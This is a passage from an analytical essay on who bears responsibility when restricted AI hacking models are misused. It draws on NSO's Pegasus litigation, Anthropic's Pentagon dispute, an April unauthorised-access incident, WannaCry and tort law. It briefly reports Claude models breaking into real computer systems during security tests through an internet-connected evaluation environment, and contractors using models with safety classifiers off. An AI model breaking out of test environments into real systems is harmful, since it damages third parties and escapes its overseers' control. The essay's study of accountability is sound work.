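Suppose that an interior ministry uses a restricted model to break into the phones of people organising a peaceful protest, and that a national statute allows it. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond obeying local law, so the statute doesn't excuse the developer. If the developer knew what the ministry wanted the model for, it contributed to the abuse. If it believed the ministry was protecting a power grid, it was linked to the abuse and should use whatever leverage it has. The principles are less help with uses that many people find repugnant but that violate no agreed human right,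 such as some uses of weapons that choose their own targets in a war between armies.

### NSO Group's defence

The case of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells Pegasus spyware to governments, has been a long-running test of the claim that customers alone are to blame. Pegasus takes over a phone and copies its messages, calls and photographs. Customers have used it against journalists, lawyers and activists as well as suspected criminals. According to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*, NSO has repeatedly maintained that the system "is operated solely by our clients" and that its staff have no access to what the clients collect.

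WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 devices. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a federal judge in California let the case proceed the following July, unconvinced that NSO had only followed its customers' directions. NSO also argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it served, but an appeals court rejected that argument in 2021.

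WhatsApp's filings quote a former employee of an NSO affiliate, who said a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install". NSO's chief executive, who was its chief operating officer at the time of the attacks, testified that NSO and the system, rather than customers, handled installing Pegasus through WhatsApp. Another executive said NSO had obtained the WhatsApp accounts used in the attacks and controlled the servers that delivered the spyware.

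Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), which draws on documents from the case, describes in more detail how NSO and its customers divide the work. The customer keeps the dashboard and the stolen data on its own premises. NSO runs the network that sends the attacks and hides who is behind them. Each licence limits the number of targets and the countries where they may be, and the system checks a target's phone number and location against those terms before it attacks. NSO also appears to run a system called "Abuse Prevention", but the restrictions Amnesty describes, such as a waiting period between attempts on the same person, protect NSO and its customer from discovery.

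NSO has given different accounts of whether it can see misuse. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a court brief by eleven human rights and press freedom groups, quotes two of them. The company said that it sometimes can't get enough data to tell whether misuse occurred, while its co-founder claimed that it could not act without being able to check. The brief supports WhatsApp and chooses quotations that help its case. NSO may be able to inspect some records after a complaint but not during an attack. But its ability to block targets by country at least shows that it can build limits into its product when it wants to.

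WhatsApp won its case against NSO Group on liability in late 2024. A jury then awarded it $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, for a total of about $4.4 million. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that she also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The order doesn't cover NSO's customers or Meta's other products.

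NSO took in at least $31 million in revenue in 2019, so it can bear the damages. The injunction could cost it far more, and NSO told the court that the injunction might put it out of business. NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

The injunction has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, but she refused on 16 October because she found the evidence too thin. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, explains that WhatsApp relied on one engineer, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO, and would not fully reveal the engineer's methods for fear of teaching spyware makers to avoid detection. A clinic attacked with a restricted AI model would find it even harder to prove its case, because the best evidence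 would be in the developer's logs, which the clinic might not know existed. This is a good reason to require developers to preserve such records and show them to a court.

The WhatsApp case shows how weak a seller's defence becomes when the seller runs part of the attack. The developer of a hosted AI model is in a similar position, since the model runs on the developer's computers, or its cloud partner's, when it writes the exploit a recipient asks for. The case does not establish that a seller answers for everything its customers do. WhatsApp sued over NSO's own part in attacks through its service, and WhatsApp won the money rather than the 1,400 people whose devices were attacked.

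A developer can't take credit for controlling its model closely and also say, when something goes wrong, that the customer was in sole control. The comparison between Anthropic and NSO is useful for this narrow point, though the companies are plainly different. NSO built Pegasus to enter phones in secret and charged governments up to $6.8 million a year to use it through WhatsApp, whereas most of the stated uses of Mythos are defensive and Anthropic keeps logs to catch misuse.

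### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic tried to keep some control over how the US Defense Department used Claude, and the department objected. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them, but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

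These exceptions were narrow, since by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a way to exclude suppliers whose products might be sabotaged, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the Act would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using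 its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts and has so far won in one. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and set aside the designation it was reviewing. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge accepted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

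A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is needed because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever.

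Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deceit, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. Anthropic has since argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

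The majority's reasoning complicates the argument from control. A developer that can correct a model has a duty to use that power well, but a customer who depends on the model can reasonably see the same power as a threat.

### May a company set terms for an elected government?

Critics of Anthropic argue that decisions about war belong to an elected government, within limits set by legislators and courts, and that nobody elected Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) adds a practical worry about "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A company may criticise the government or turn down its business, he says, but a supplier of something vital shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. An officer planning a rescue can't call Anthropic to ask whether reading a city's phone records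 counts as mass surveillance. The Pentagon thought it had an example of the problem when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in what press reports identified as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

Critics can also argue that the next company may set worse conditions. A developer might refuse to serve government agencies while a party it disliked was in office, and it too would say it was acting on conscience.

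On the other side, refusing to sell for a particular purpose is different from commanding an army. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei offered to help move the military to one of them. A supplier also knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't, including when the product isn't fit for a use that is lawful.

Limiting a model to "lawful" uses is also a weaker restriction than it sounds, because officials often decide in secret what the law allows. For years, the US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under its own reading of a statute. In 2015, an appeals court held that the statute had never allowed this. A supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had to trust the government's reading.

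It seems right that a company may set such conditions, within limits that reflect the critics' concerns. It should state them before the government comes to depend on the product, base them on what the model can reliably do or on the rights of people outside the contract, apply them to every administration alike, and not add new ones in the middle of an operation. Its case for setting conditions weakens when the government can't buy a comparable model elsewhere, as was true of Mythos Preview in April.

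Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, credits Anthropic for its resistance but thinks the episode exposes a gap. Anthropic trains its mainline models on a published "constitution" that tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, but the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. That left only a contract to prevent the military from using Claude in the forbidden ways. Claude was reportedly still helping to identify targets in Iran after the President's ban, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. Abiri concludes that legislatures and treaties should decide such questions, so that they don't depend on one chief executive's courage. That goal is persuasive, but until a legislature acts, the supplier still has to decide what it will sell.

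### Mythos at the NSA

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the NSA, one of its own agencies, was reportedly using Mythos. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* repeats that the NSA and other agencies kept using Mythos despite the Pentagon's warnings. This is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and weak evidence by itself, but the California judge also found in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

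She took this as a sign that officials didn't really fear sabotage. A more charitable reading is that a misbehaving model can do less damage when looking for flaws in a laboratory than when helping to run a battle. The department had allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which might explain some continued use, but adopting a new model is hard to square with phasing out a supplier.

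The NSA is a difficult recipient for Anthropic because it has a use for unrepaired flaws. If the agency finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. The US government has had a published process for weighing that choice since 2017, but officials make the individual decisions in secret. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA appears to have published the terms on which the agency uses Mythos.

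Anthropic could reasonably ask the NSA to agree to report flaws the model finds in widely used software to the software's maker within a fixed time, unless someone outside the agency approves an exception. Otherwise, a programme meant to give defenders a head start might add to a stock of unrepaired flaws. If Anthropic can see as little of the NSA's work as it can of Claude Gov, it couldn't check whether the agency complied, so an inspector with a security clearance would have to.

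### What continued control costs the recipient

Every power that lets a developer prevent misuse also gives it some control over honest recipients. To monitor an electricity company's use of Mythos, Anthropic must be able to see descriptions of the security flaws in that company's systems. Anyone who stole the monitoring logs could learn how to attack many of the world's most important organisations at once, so the developer has to protect the logs at least as well as the model.

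The Pegasus documents suggest that a provider can see some of what a customer does without seeing all of it. NSO told customers that its support centre could see security alerts but not the targets or the data collected from them. A developer could similarly let software raise alerts and let staff read the underlying requests only with a second person's approval, or have an outside auditor read them. But a seller may arrange not to know what its customers do and then plead ignorance, so somebody independent needs to be able to check.

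Recipients also come to depend on the model. Even the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. A bank that lays off half its security testers because Mythos is faster will find them hard to rehire. It may then accept higher prices or harsher terms because leaving would be worse.

Access can end without warning, as it did on 12 June when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the government's letter. A customer halfway through repairing a serious flaw lost its tool that evening through no fault of its own. Anthropic had no notice to pass on, but a developer can prepare for a sudden shutdown by letting recipients download their findings as they go, keeping an older model available where the law allows, and saying in the contract who else might order one. Except in an emergency, it should also give notice and a chance to reply before withdrawing access by its own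 decision.

These drawbacks limit how the developer may carry out its duties, but don't remove those duties. It should collect no more information than it needs to detect serious misuse, and not use what it learns to sell products or compete with the recipient.

### What recipients owe in return

A recipient gets protection early while others wait, and its carelessness can hurt people who had no say in choosing it. It therefore has duties of its own to those people as well as to the developer.

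The recipient has to keep the model away from anyone without permission. That requires giving each person a separate login, keeping an up-to-date list of who has one, and removing access on the day someone leaves. The developer's monitoring can't replace these controls, because the recipient knows its staff and contractors far better than the developer does. When a login goes missing, the recipient should tell the developer within hours, even if it is embarrassed and not yet sure whether anyone has used the login. Developers can encourage this by treating a prompt report more leniently than a concealed loss.

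A recipient should also act on the flaws it finds with the model. A software company that asks for Mythos and then does nothing about a list of 400 serious flaws has exposed other people to risk without benefiting them. It should repair its own products quickly and report flaws in shared components to their maintainers, preferably with a tested patch. A large company that builds its products on a volunteer's code can afford to pay for the repair too.

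A recipient's obligations depend on its resources and its powers. A developer shouldn't expect a hospital with two security staff to keep records as thorough as a bank's, and if it gives the hospital access, it should supply some of the protection itself. A government agency owes more than a company because it can search homes and jail people, and often nobody outside can inspect its use of the model. The agency should be able to identify the law that permits each kind of use, keep records that it can't secretly delete, and show them to a court or legislative committee cleared to read them. If it refuses the developer's oversight because its work is secret, it has even more reason to accept oversight from a court or committee.

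## How responsibility divides when unauthorised people gain access

In April 2026 somebody failed in duties of this kind, and a few unauthorised people used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody has reported any damage. Several parties contributed to the access failure, and each could blame someone else.

### What happened in April

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. It relied on documents and one unnamed person, who said that a few members of a private online forum had used the model regularly since launch day. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, so the basic claim is fairly well supported. The group got in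 through one member's position at an Anthropic contractor, with help from information leaked from the AI training start-up Mercor.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or gone beyond that vendor.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's report that the group had carried out no cyberattacks and still had access when the story ran. The group's motive is less clear. The Next Web reported that the group described itself as curious, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If that was its reason, the group might attempt such tasks once it no longer feared being caught.

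Anthropic published a fuller account on 14 August in a risk report, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. The account may not describe the same events. In April, contractors at data-labelling vendors gained access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for roughly two weeks. They took no model weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. An outside tip had alerted the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which adds that a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work.

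Anthropic's account matches the press story on the month, the vendor and the two-week period. The accounts match less closely on who was involved, since the press described a forum group with one contractor in it and Anthropic described several contractors. If both accounts concern the same events, Anthropic reacted quickly once somebody told it, but its own monitoring had missed the intruders for two weeks.

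Much of the story never became public. In April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut off the group or whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities. The August account answers the first question only if it concerns the same people. Anthropic has apparently never named the vendor, published the logs, or said what its contract required the vendor to do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing a good deal that it didn't have to, on the assumption that it has not left out the worst. Outsiders have to make that assumption because no public body has made Anthropic disclose the rest.

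### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than blame whoever was in charge or the whole organisation. The person in charge may have known nothing, and blaming the whole organisation means no particular person has to answer for anything.

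The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues use a narrower definition in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), where the problem arises when a group is responsible for a harm but none of its members is.

Not knowing who is at fault calls for a different remedy than no one being at fault. If one of five night watchmen left a door open and nobody knows which, an investigation can find out. But if all five did everything their jobs required, and the door stood open because checking it was nobody's job, an investigation will find no one to blame. The useful response is to give someone that job before the next night.

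Outsiders can't yet tell which kind of case the April incident was. The vendor may have ignored its contract, in which case the missing logs and papers would show it. Or the vendor may have done everything its contract required, while Anthropic required at least as much of its vendors as other developers did. Both companies would then have met the usual standard, and that standard would have been too low.

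Philosophers disagree about the details, but most accounts of blame use some version of four conditions:

- **Contribution.** The party did something, or left something undone, that helped the harm to happen.
- **Knowledge.** The party knew of the danger or should have known.
- **Control.** The party could have acted differently, and doing so would have made a difference.
- **Breach of duty.** The party fell short of what it owed to others.

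Van de Poel himself lists five conditions, because he separates the capacity to act responsibly from the freedom to do so. The table applies the four conditions to what happened in April, assuming that the press story and Anthropic's August account describe the same events.

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Breach of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Let a vendor's systems reach the model | Knew the model was a target, but not that strangers were using it | Could limit what vendors reached, and could end access in 90 minutes | Probably, in supervising vendors and watching for misuse |
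| Vendor | Gave the contractor a position that made the access possible | Unknown | Could restrict and check its own staff | Probably, but the contract is secret |
| Contractor | Opened the way for the group | Almost certainly knew that Anthropic forbade it | Complete | Yes |
| Unauthorised users | Used the model and kept quiet | Knew that Anthropic had restricted it | Complete, since they could stop or report it | Yes, though without reported damage |
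| Government | None directly; it had set no rules for guarding such models | Officials had discussed the model with Anthropic | Could propose rules, but had no hold over the vendor | Doubtful |

The contractor and the users are the easiest to judge. Curiosity is a better motive than greed, but they told no one that the restriction had failed, even though Anthropic had publicly said the model was dangerous.

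The government is hard to blame for the unauthorised access in April. It did not choose the vendor, and its cyber agency, CISA, had no access to Mythos and was not part of Project Glasswing, according to Tech Brew (2026), citing Axios. It would be much easier to blame for a similar failure today, because it now helps decide who gets access to these models.

The evidence on the developer's responsibility is mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by early April the company had concluded that "exposure was growing faster than our defenses" and had recognised that Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers. This is strong evidence that Anthropic knew about the risk. The company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which is evidence of care.

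The supervision of vendors looks worse. rud.is reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, roughly 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers for Anthropic's vendors used models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Only the vendors had vetted these people. The setting that removed the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse. Still, a company that leaves the vetting of 50,000 people to its suppliers should expect a few to be untrustworthy. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He was talking about recipients, but a large pool of contractors creates the same risk.

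Mercor isn't in the table, although its leak made the access easier. It had no control over Mythos Preview and could hardly have foreseen this use of the leaked information. It may well be to blame for its own breach but not for Anthropic's.

A developer's account of a vendor's failure needs careful reading. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, because someone had wrongly left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says its internal security "was not a contributing factor". In the same post, it says it had largely relied on one layer of defence where it needed several, and that outside evaluations were the main gap in its security drive. Both statements can be true if "internal security" means the protection of Anthropic's own network, but a reader who saw only the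 first would think the evaluator alone had failed. Anthropic has since made outside testers of its unreleased models commit to stricter practices, and in August it was drafting similar ones for Mythos 5 recipients.

### The same access, with an attack on a hospital

Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, asks readers to imagine the consequences if the next people to gain access were criminals. In one such case, everything in April happens as reported, except that one more man joins the forum in the second week. He uses the model to break into a hospital and locks its records for ransom. The hospital refuses to pay and cancels a week of operations, and a patient waiting for one of them dies.

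In the fatal version of the case, the contractor, the vendor and the developer behave exactly as they did in the real one. It seems odd to call them more careless because a stranger turned out to be a criminal, but equally odd to treat them as though nobody had died. Thomas Nagel discussed this puzzle in "Moral Luck" (1979), using two equally negligent drivers, only one of whom has a child run into his path. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman later suggested separating how much someone is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. On his view, the vendor is no more blameworthy than in the real case, but it has a death to answer for as well as a breach. It follows that Anthropic and its vendor had as much reason to correct their mistakes after a harmless access failure as they would have had after a fatal one. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents labels the real case a "hazard" rather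 than an "incident" because nobody reported any harm. That label describes the outcome, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about the conduct.

The vendor and the developer will want to argue that the attacker chose freely, so the death is his doing and not theirs. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic defence of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that people usually trace a harm back to a free and deliberate act and stop there. Bernard Williams added a moral reason in 1973. If people were as responsible for what they fail to prevent others from doing as for what they do themselves, anyone could be made to answer for every wrongdoer they might have stopped.

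But Hart and Honoré accepted that people can be responsible for harm when they wrongly give others the opportunity to do it. A bank hires a guard because some people will freely choose to rob it, so a guard who falls asleep can't excuse himself by saying that the robbers chose to come in. Likewise, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because some people would choose to misuse it, and everyone who agreed to help guard it took on the duty of keeping those people out. Limiting responsibility to people who had such a duty answers Williams's worry. The company that made the attacker's laptop also contributed to the attack, but nobody had asked it to screen its buyers.

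Because the attacker chose to attack a hospital, he is to blame for the attack, and the others are to blame for leaving him the means. His choice can also reduce their blame if he did something no sensible precaution would have stopped, such as spending two years winning the vendor's trust.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin draw finer distinctions in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their cases is the refugee camps that followed the Rwandan genocide, where aid workers knew that some of the killers controlled the food the agencies brought. The aid workers did not share the killers' purpose, but Lepora and Goodin argue that people can be complicit in a wrong if they contribute to it and know, or should know, that they are doing so. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution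 matters to it, how freely and knowingly they acted, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's aims. Contributing may even be right overall, as feeding starving refugees might be, though the help it gives to wrongdoers still counts morally against it.

By these standards the contractor is complicit in the hospital attack. They acted freely, their contribution was essential, and anyone who had read the news about Mythos would know what it could do for a criminal. They are less to blame than the attacker because they didn't share the attacker's aim, but they are still to blame.

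An older member of the forum had only built websites with the model. If he saw the newcomer scanning a hospital's network and said nothing, his silence was a worse failing than building the websites, because it left open a route that Anthropic could have closed in an hour and a half.

It is less natural to call the vendor and the developer complicit, because neither knew that the group existed. Lepora and Goodin's "should have known" could stretch to cover them, but many philosophers reserve the word for people who knowingly help, and would call these two careless. They would still be to blame, just as a guard who falls asleep is to blame without being the robbers' accomplice. But if the vendor had learned about the group on the third day and kept quiet to protect its contract, it would have been complicit, and its share of the blame would have been much closer to the attacker's.

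### Blame has no fixed total, but compensation does

Blaming the attacker more does not mean blaming everyone else less. People often assume it does, a mistake the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy". If two guards are on duty and both fall asleep, each has failed completely at the same job. Neither is less to blame because the other slept too, and a third sleeping guard would not change that.

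The attacker can therefore be fully to blame for the attack while the contractor is fully to blame for letting him in. Likewise, a vendor's carelessness does not by itself count in the developer's favour. Finding another culprit does not usually excuse a company unless it shows that the company had less control, or less reason to suspect, than people had supposed. Companies sometimes present it as an excuse even when it shows neither.

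Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided. If the attack costs the hospital $10 million, the payments it receives should total $10 million. If two parties were each fully to blame and each paid that amount, the hospital would profit from the attack. Deciding who was to blame therefore doesn't settle how much each party should pay. Fines needn't equal anyone's loss, because their purpose is to punish or deter.

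### Four ways to divide the bill

Suppose the hospital's losses come to $10 million, excluding the patient's death, which money cannot repair. The attacker has vanished. The contractor has savings of $100,000, the vendor could pay up to $5 million, and the developer up to $495 million. These figures and the shares in the table are invented, and a reasonable arbitrator might well set the shares differently.

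| Basis for dividing the loss | Attacker | Contractor | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault: how badly each behaved | $5.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | $1.0m |
| Control: how well each could have secured the model | $0 | $1.0m | $4.0m | $5.0m |
| Benefit: what each earned from the arrangement | $0 | $0.1m | $0.9m | $9.0m |
| Ability to pay: what each can afford | $0 | about $0 | $0.1m | $9.9m |

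Fault is the only basis on which the attacker owes anything, which is a strong reason to start with it. It also gives each party a financial reason to behave better. But the worst offenders often can't pay. Here the hospital would collect $100,000 from the contractor, $2 million from the vendor and $1 million from the developer, and bear the other $6.9 million itself.

Dividing responsibility by control assigns it to whoever is best placed to prevent the next attack. A developer that expects to pay half of every such loss will take more interest in how its vendors check their staff. But if control were the only test, a careful developer would owe as much as a reckless one with the same powers. Developers would also have a reason to hold less control than they should, for instance by letting a vendor run a system that they could monitor better themselves.

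Under the benefit principle, whoever profits from a risk should bear its costs. The developer earns money from the model and the vendor earns fees, while the hospital in this example never had access. But benefit is hard to measure. Millions of people are safer because recipients used Mythos to repair their software, and the hospital may have installed some of those repairs. If everyone who benefits should pay, the public should bear much of the cost.

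Charging whoever can most easily pay gets the hospital its money fastest, but ability to pay is a poor reason by itself to charge anyone. It would also justify charging a rich company with no connection to the attack.

The best answer probably combines them in stages. Fault sets the first shares. When someone can't pay, the others who were at fault cover the gap before the hospital does. In the example, the vendor's fault was twice the developer's, so the vendor would take on $4.6 million of the missing $6.9 million and the developer $2.3 million. That would bring the vendor's bill to $6.6 million, which is more than it has. It therefore pays its whole $5 million, and the developer makes up the total:

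$0.1m + $5.0m + $4.9m = $10m.

The developer now pays 49% of the loss although it was only 10% at fault. It can fairly complain, and if the attacker is ever found and can pay, he should reimburse the developer. But the alternative was for the hospital, which was not at fault, to pay 69%. An arbitrator might also reduce the vendor's share to keep it in business, and the developer would then pay still more.

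The harder case is when only the attacker and the contractor did wrong. Under the UN's guidance for businesses, a developer that was merely linked to the harm would be expected to use its influence, but not to pay. Under the argument from benefit, the developer should still pay something, since it chose to run a risky business and the hospital didn't choose to be exposed to the risk. A fund could address both points. If each of 200 recipients of a restricted model, or the developer on behalf of the poorer ones, paid $50,000 a year into it, the fund could cover one attack of this size every year without anyone having to prove fault. It would have to charge careless members more to avoid weakening their reasons to be careful.

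The hospital may have been careless too. If it had left a published security patch uninstalled for a year, an arbitrator could reduce its compensation. Its patients shouldn't lose anything as a result, because they had no say over the hospital's computers or the developer's.

### The NSA's tools and WannaCry

A government's failure to guard dangerous software has already led to an attack on hospitals. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. In April 2017 it published a batch of them, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017.

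On 12 May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts in England, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. In December, the US and British governments publicly blamed North Korea.

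The four conditions fit the NSA fairly well. It made the tool and kept the flaw secret, it knew what the tool could do, it alone controlled how staff stored it, and guarding such tools is plainly part of its job. In its favour, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft early enough for a patch to come out two months before the attack. The audit office noted that all the affected health organisations had been running Windows systems that were unpatched or too old to get the patch, so British managers share the blame. But their failure doesn't reduce the agency's blame, because blame has no fixed total.

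The NSA has nonetheless had to answer for very little in public. It has never officially acknowledged that EternalBlue was its own, and secrecy laws stop most of the people who know from saying so. An agency can't easily be made to explain the loss of something it doesn't admit to having had. Three days after WannaCry began, Thomas Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, told reporters that the NSA had not built a tool for holding data to ransom, and blamed whoever had built one. This was the argument from the attacker's free choice, and it left out how the attackers got the exploit.

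The courts punished individuals. In 2019 Harold Martin, a contractor, was sentenced to nine years in prison for hoarding secret files at home, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers. The US government has not published a full account of how the tools got out or compensated the British hospitals. Everyone who investigated the loss with full access to the files worked for the US government or was bound by its secrecy rules. A bill to write into law the government's process for deciding whether to keep software flaws secret or disclose them failed in Congress.

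An access failure like April's is easier to contain than a published exploit such as EternalBlue, because the provider can shut off a hosted model. Stolen model weights would be more like EternalBlue, since nobody could recall them. According to rud.is, Anthropic does not claim that its protection of weights could stop a state using novel attacks, and says no other leading developer could stop one either. Anthropic published an account of its April failure, but if a model leaked from a US agency during the 30 days of early access that the June order provides for, the public might never learn of it.

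### What a public inquiry would need to establish

Congress has taken some interest in Anthropic's failures, though more in the July break-ins than in April's. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote a letter that complained the company had not released the relevant logs, raised the possibility of negligence, and called for hearings and a full investigation. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up letter, his office asked when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, to the people affected and to the government, and what Anthropic still didn't know. It also objected that the reply had not addressed two of the original questions, though a letter cannot compel a company to answer in full. Anthropic also planned an independent review of the July incidents by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which could bring in expertise but could not compel a vendor to hand over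 its records.

An inquiry into April would need the power to demand documents and testimony from the vendor and any government agency involved, as well as from Anthropic. Its members should have no stake in any of them. It would have to establish:

- whether the forum group and the contractors in the August report were the same people, and how many had access in all;
- when the first and last unauthorised uses took place, who sent the tip, and whether anyone at the vendor or Anthropic had seen a warning before it;
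- what the intruders asked the model to do, and whether the logs are complete, given that one setting had stopped part of the monitoring of vendors' staff from keeping records;
- what Anthropic's contract required of the vendor, whether anyone checked, and who decided that a vendor's staff should be able to reach a model that Anthropic was withholding from almost everyone;
- whether Anthropic changed anything once it knew about the leak at Mercor;
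- what precautions would have prevented the access, what they would have cost, and whether other developers were already taking them;
- when Anthropic told the government and the Glasswing recipients, and what they did with the information.

The inquiry could publish nearly all of this without explaining how to repeat the intrusion. It would also need to look for victims, because the claim that nobody carried out an attack comes from press accounts based largely on one unnamed source. Investigators could compare the logs with break-ins from the same weeks and warn any organisation whose systems appear in the logs. Even if they find none, the inquiry should name the party that ought to have stopped the access and require it to report, by a fixed date, what it has changed.

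## What the law makes each party answer for

A hospital attacked by someone with a stolen login to a restricted model would have to sue for compensation, because an inquiry can identify who should have stopped the intrusion but can't award compensation. No court appears to have decided such a case. Most of the hospital's claims would come from tort law, the rules on when someone must compensate a stranger for harm. American tort law varies by state, and California's matters most here because Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters there.

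The hospital's simplest claim is against the attacker. Entering a computer system without permission is a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also lets some victims sue. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April probably broke this law even if they harmed nobody. The Act less clearly covers a recipient's employee who uses a valid login for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not broken the Act by searching a licence-plate database in exchange for a bribe, because he was allowed to use the database. The employee would still break the law by entering the hospital's system, but perhaps not by misusing the model.

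Attackers often vanish or have no money, so the hospital would also look to the developer, the vendor and the recipient.

### Negligence and someone else's crime

To win a negligence claim against the developer, the hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused its loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of falling short in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

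B < P × L.

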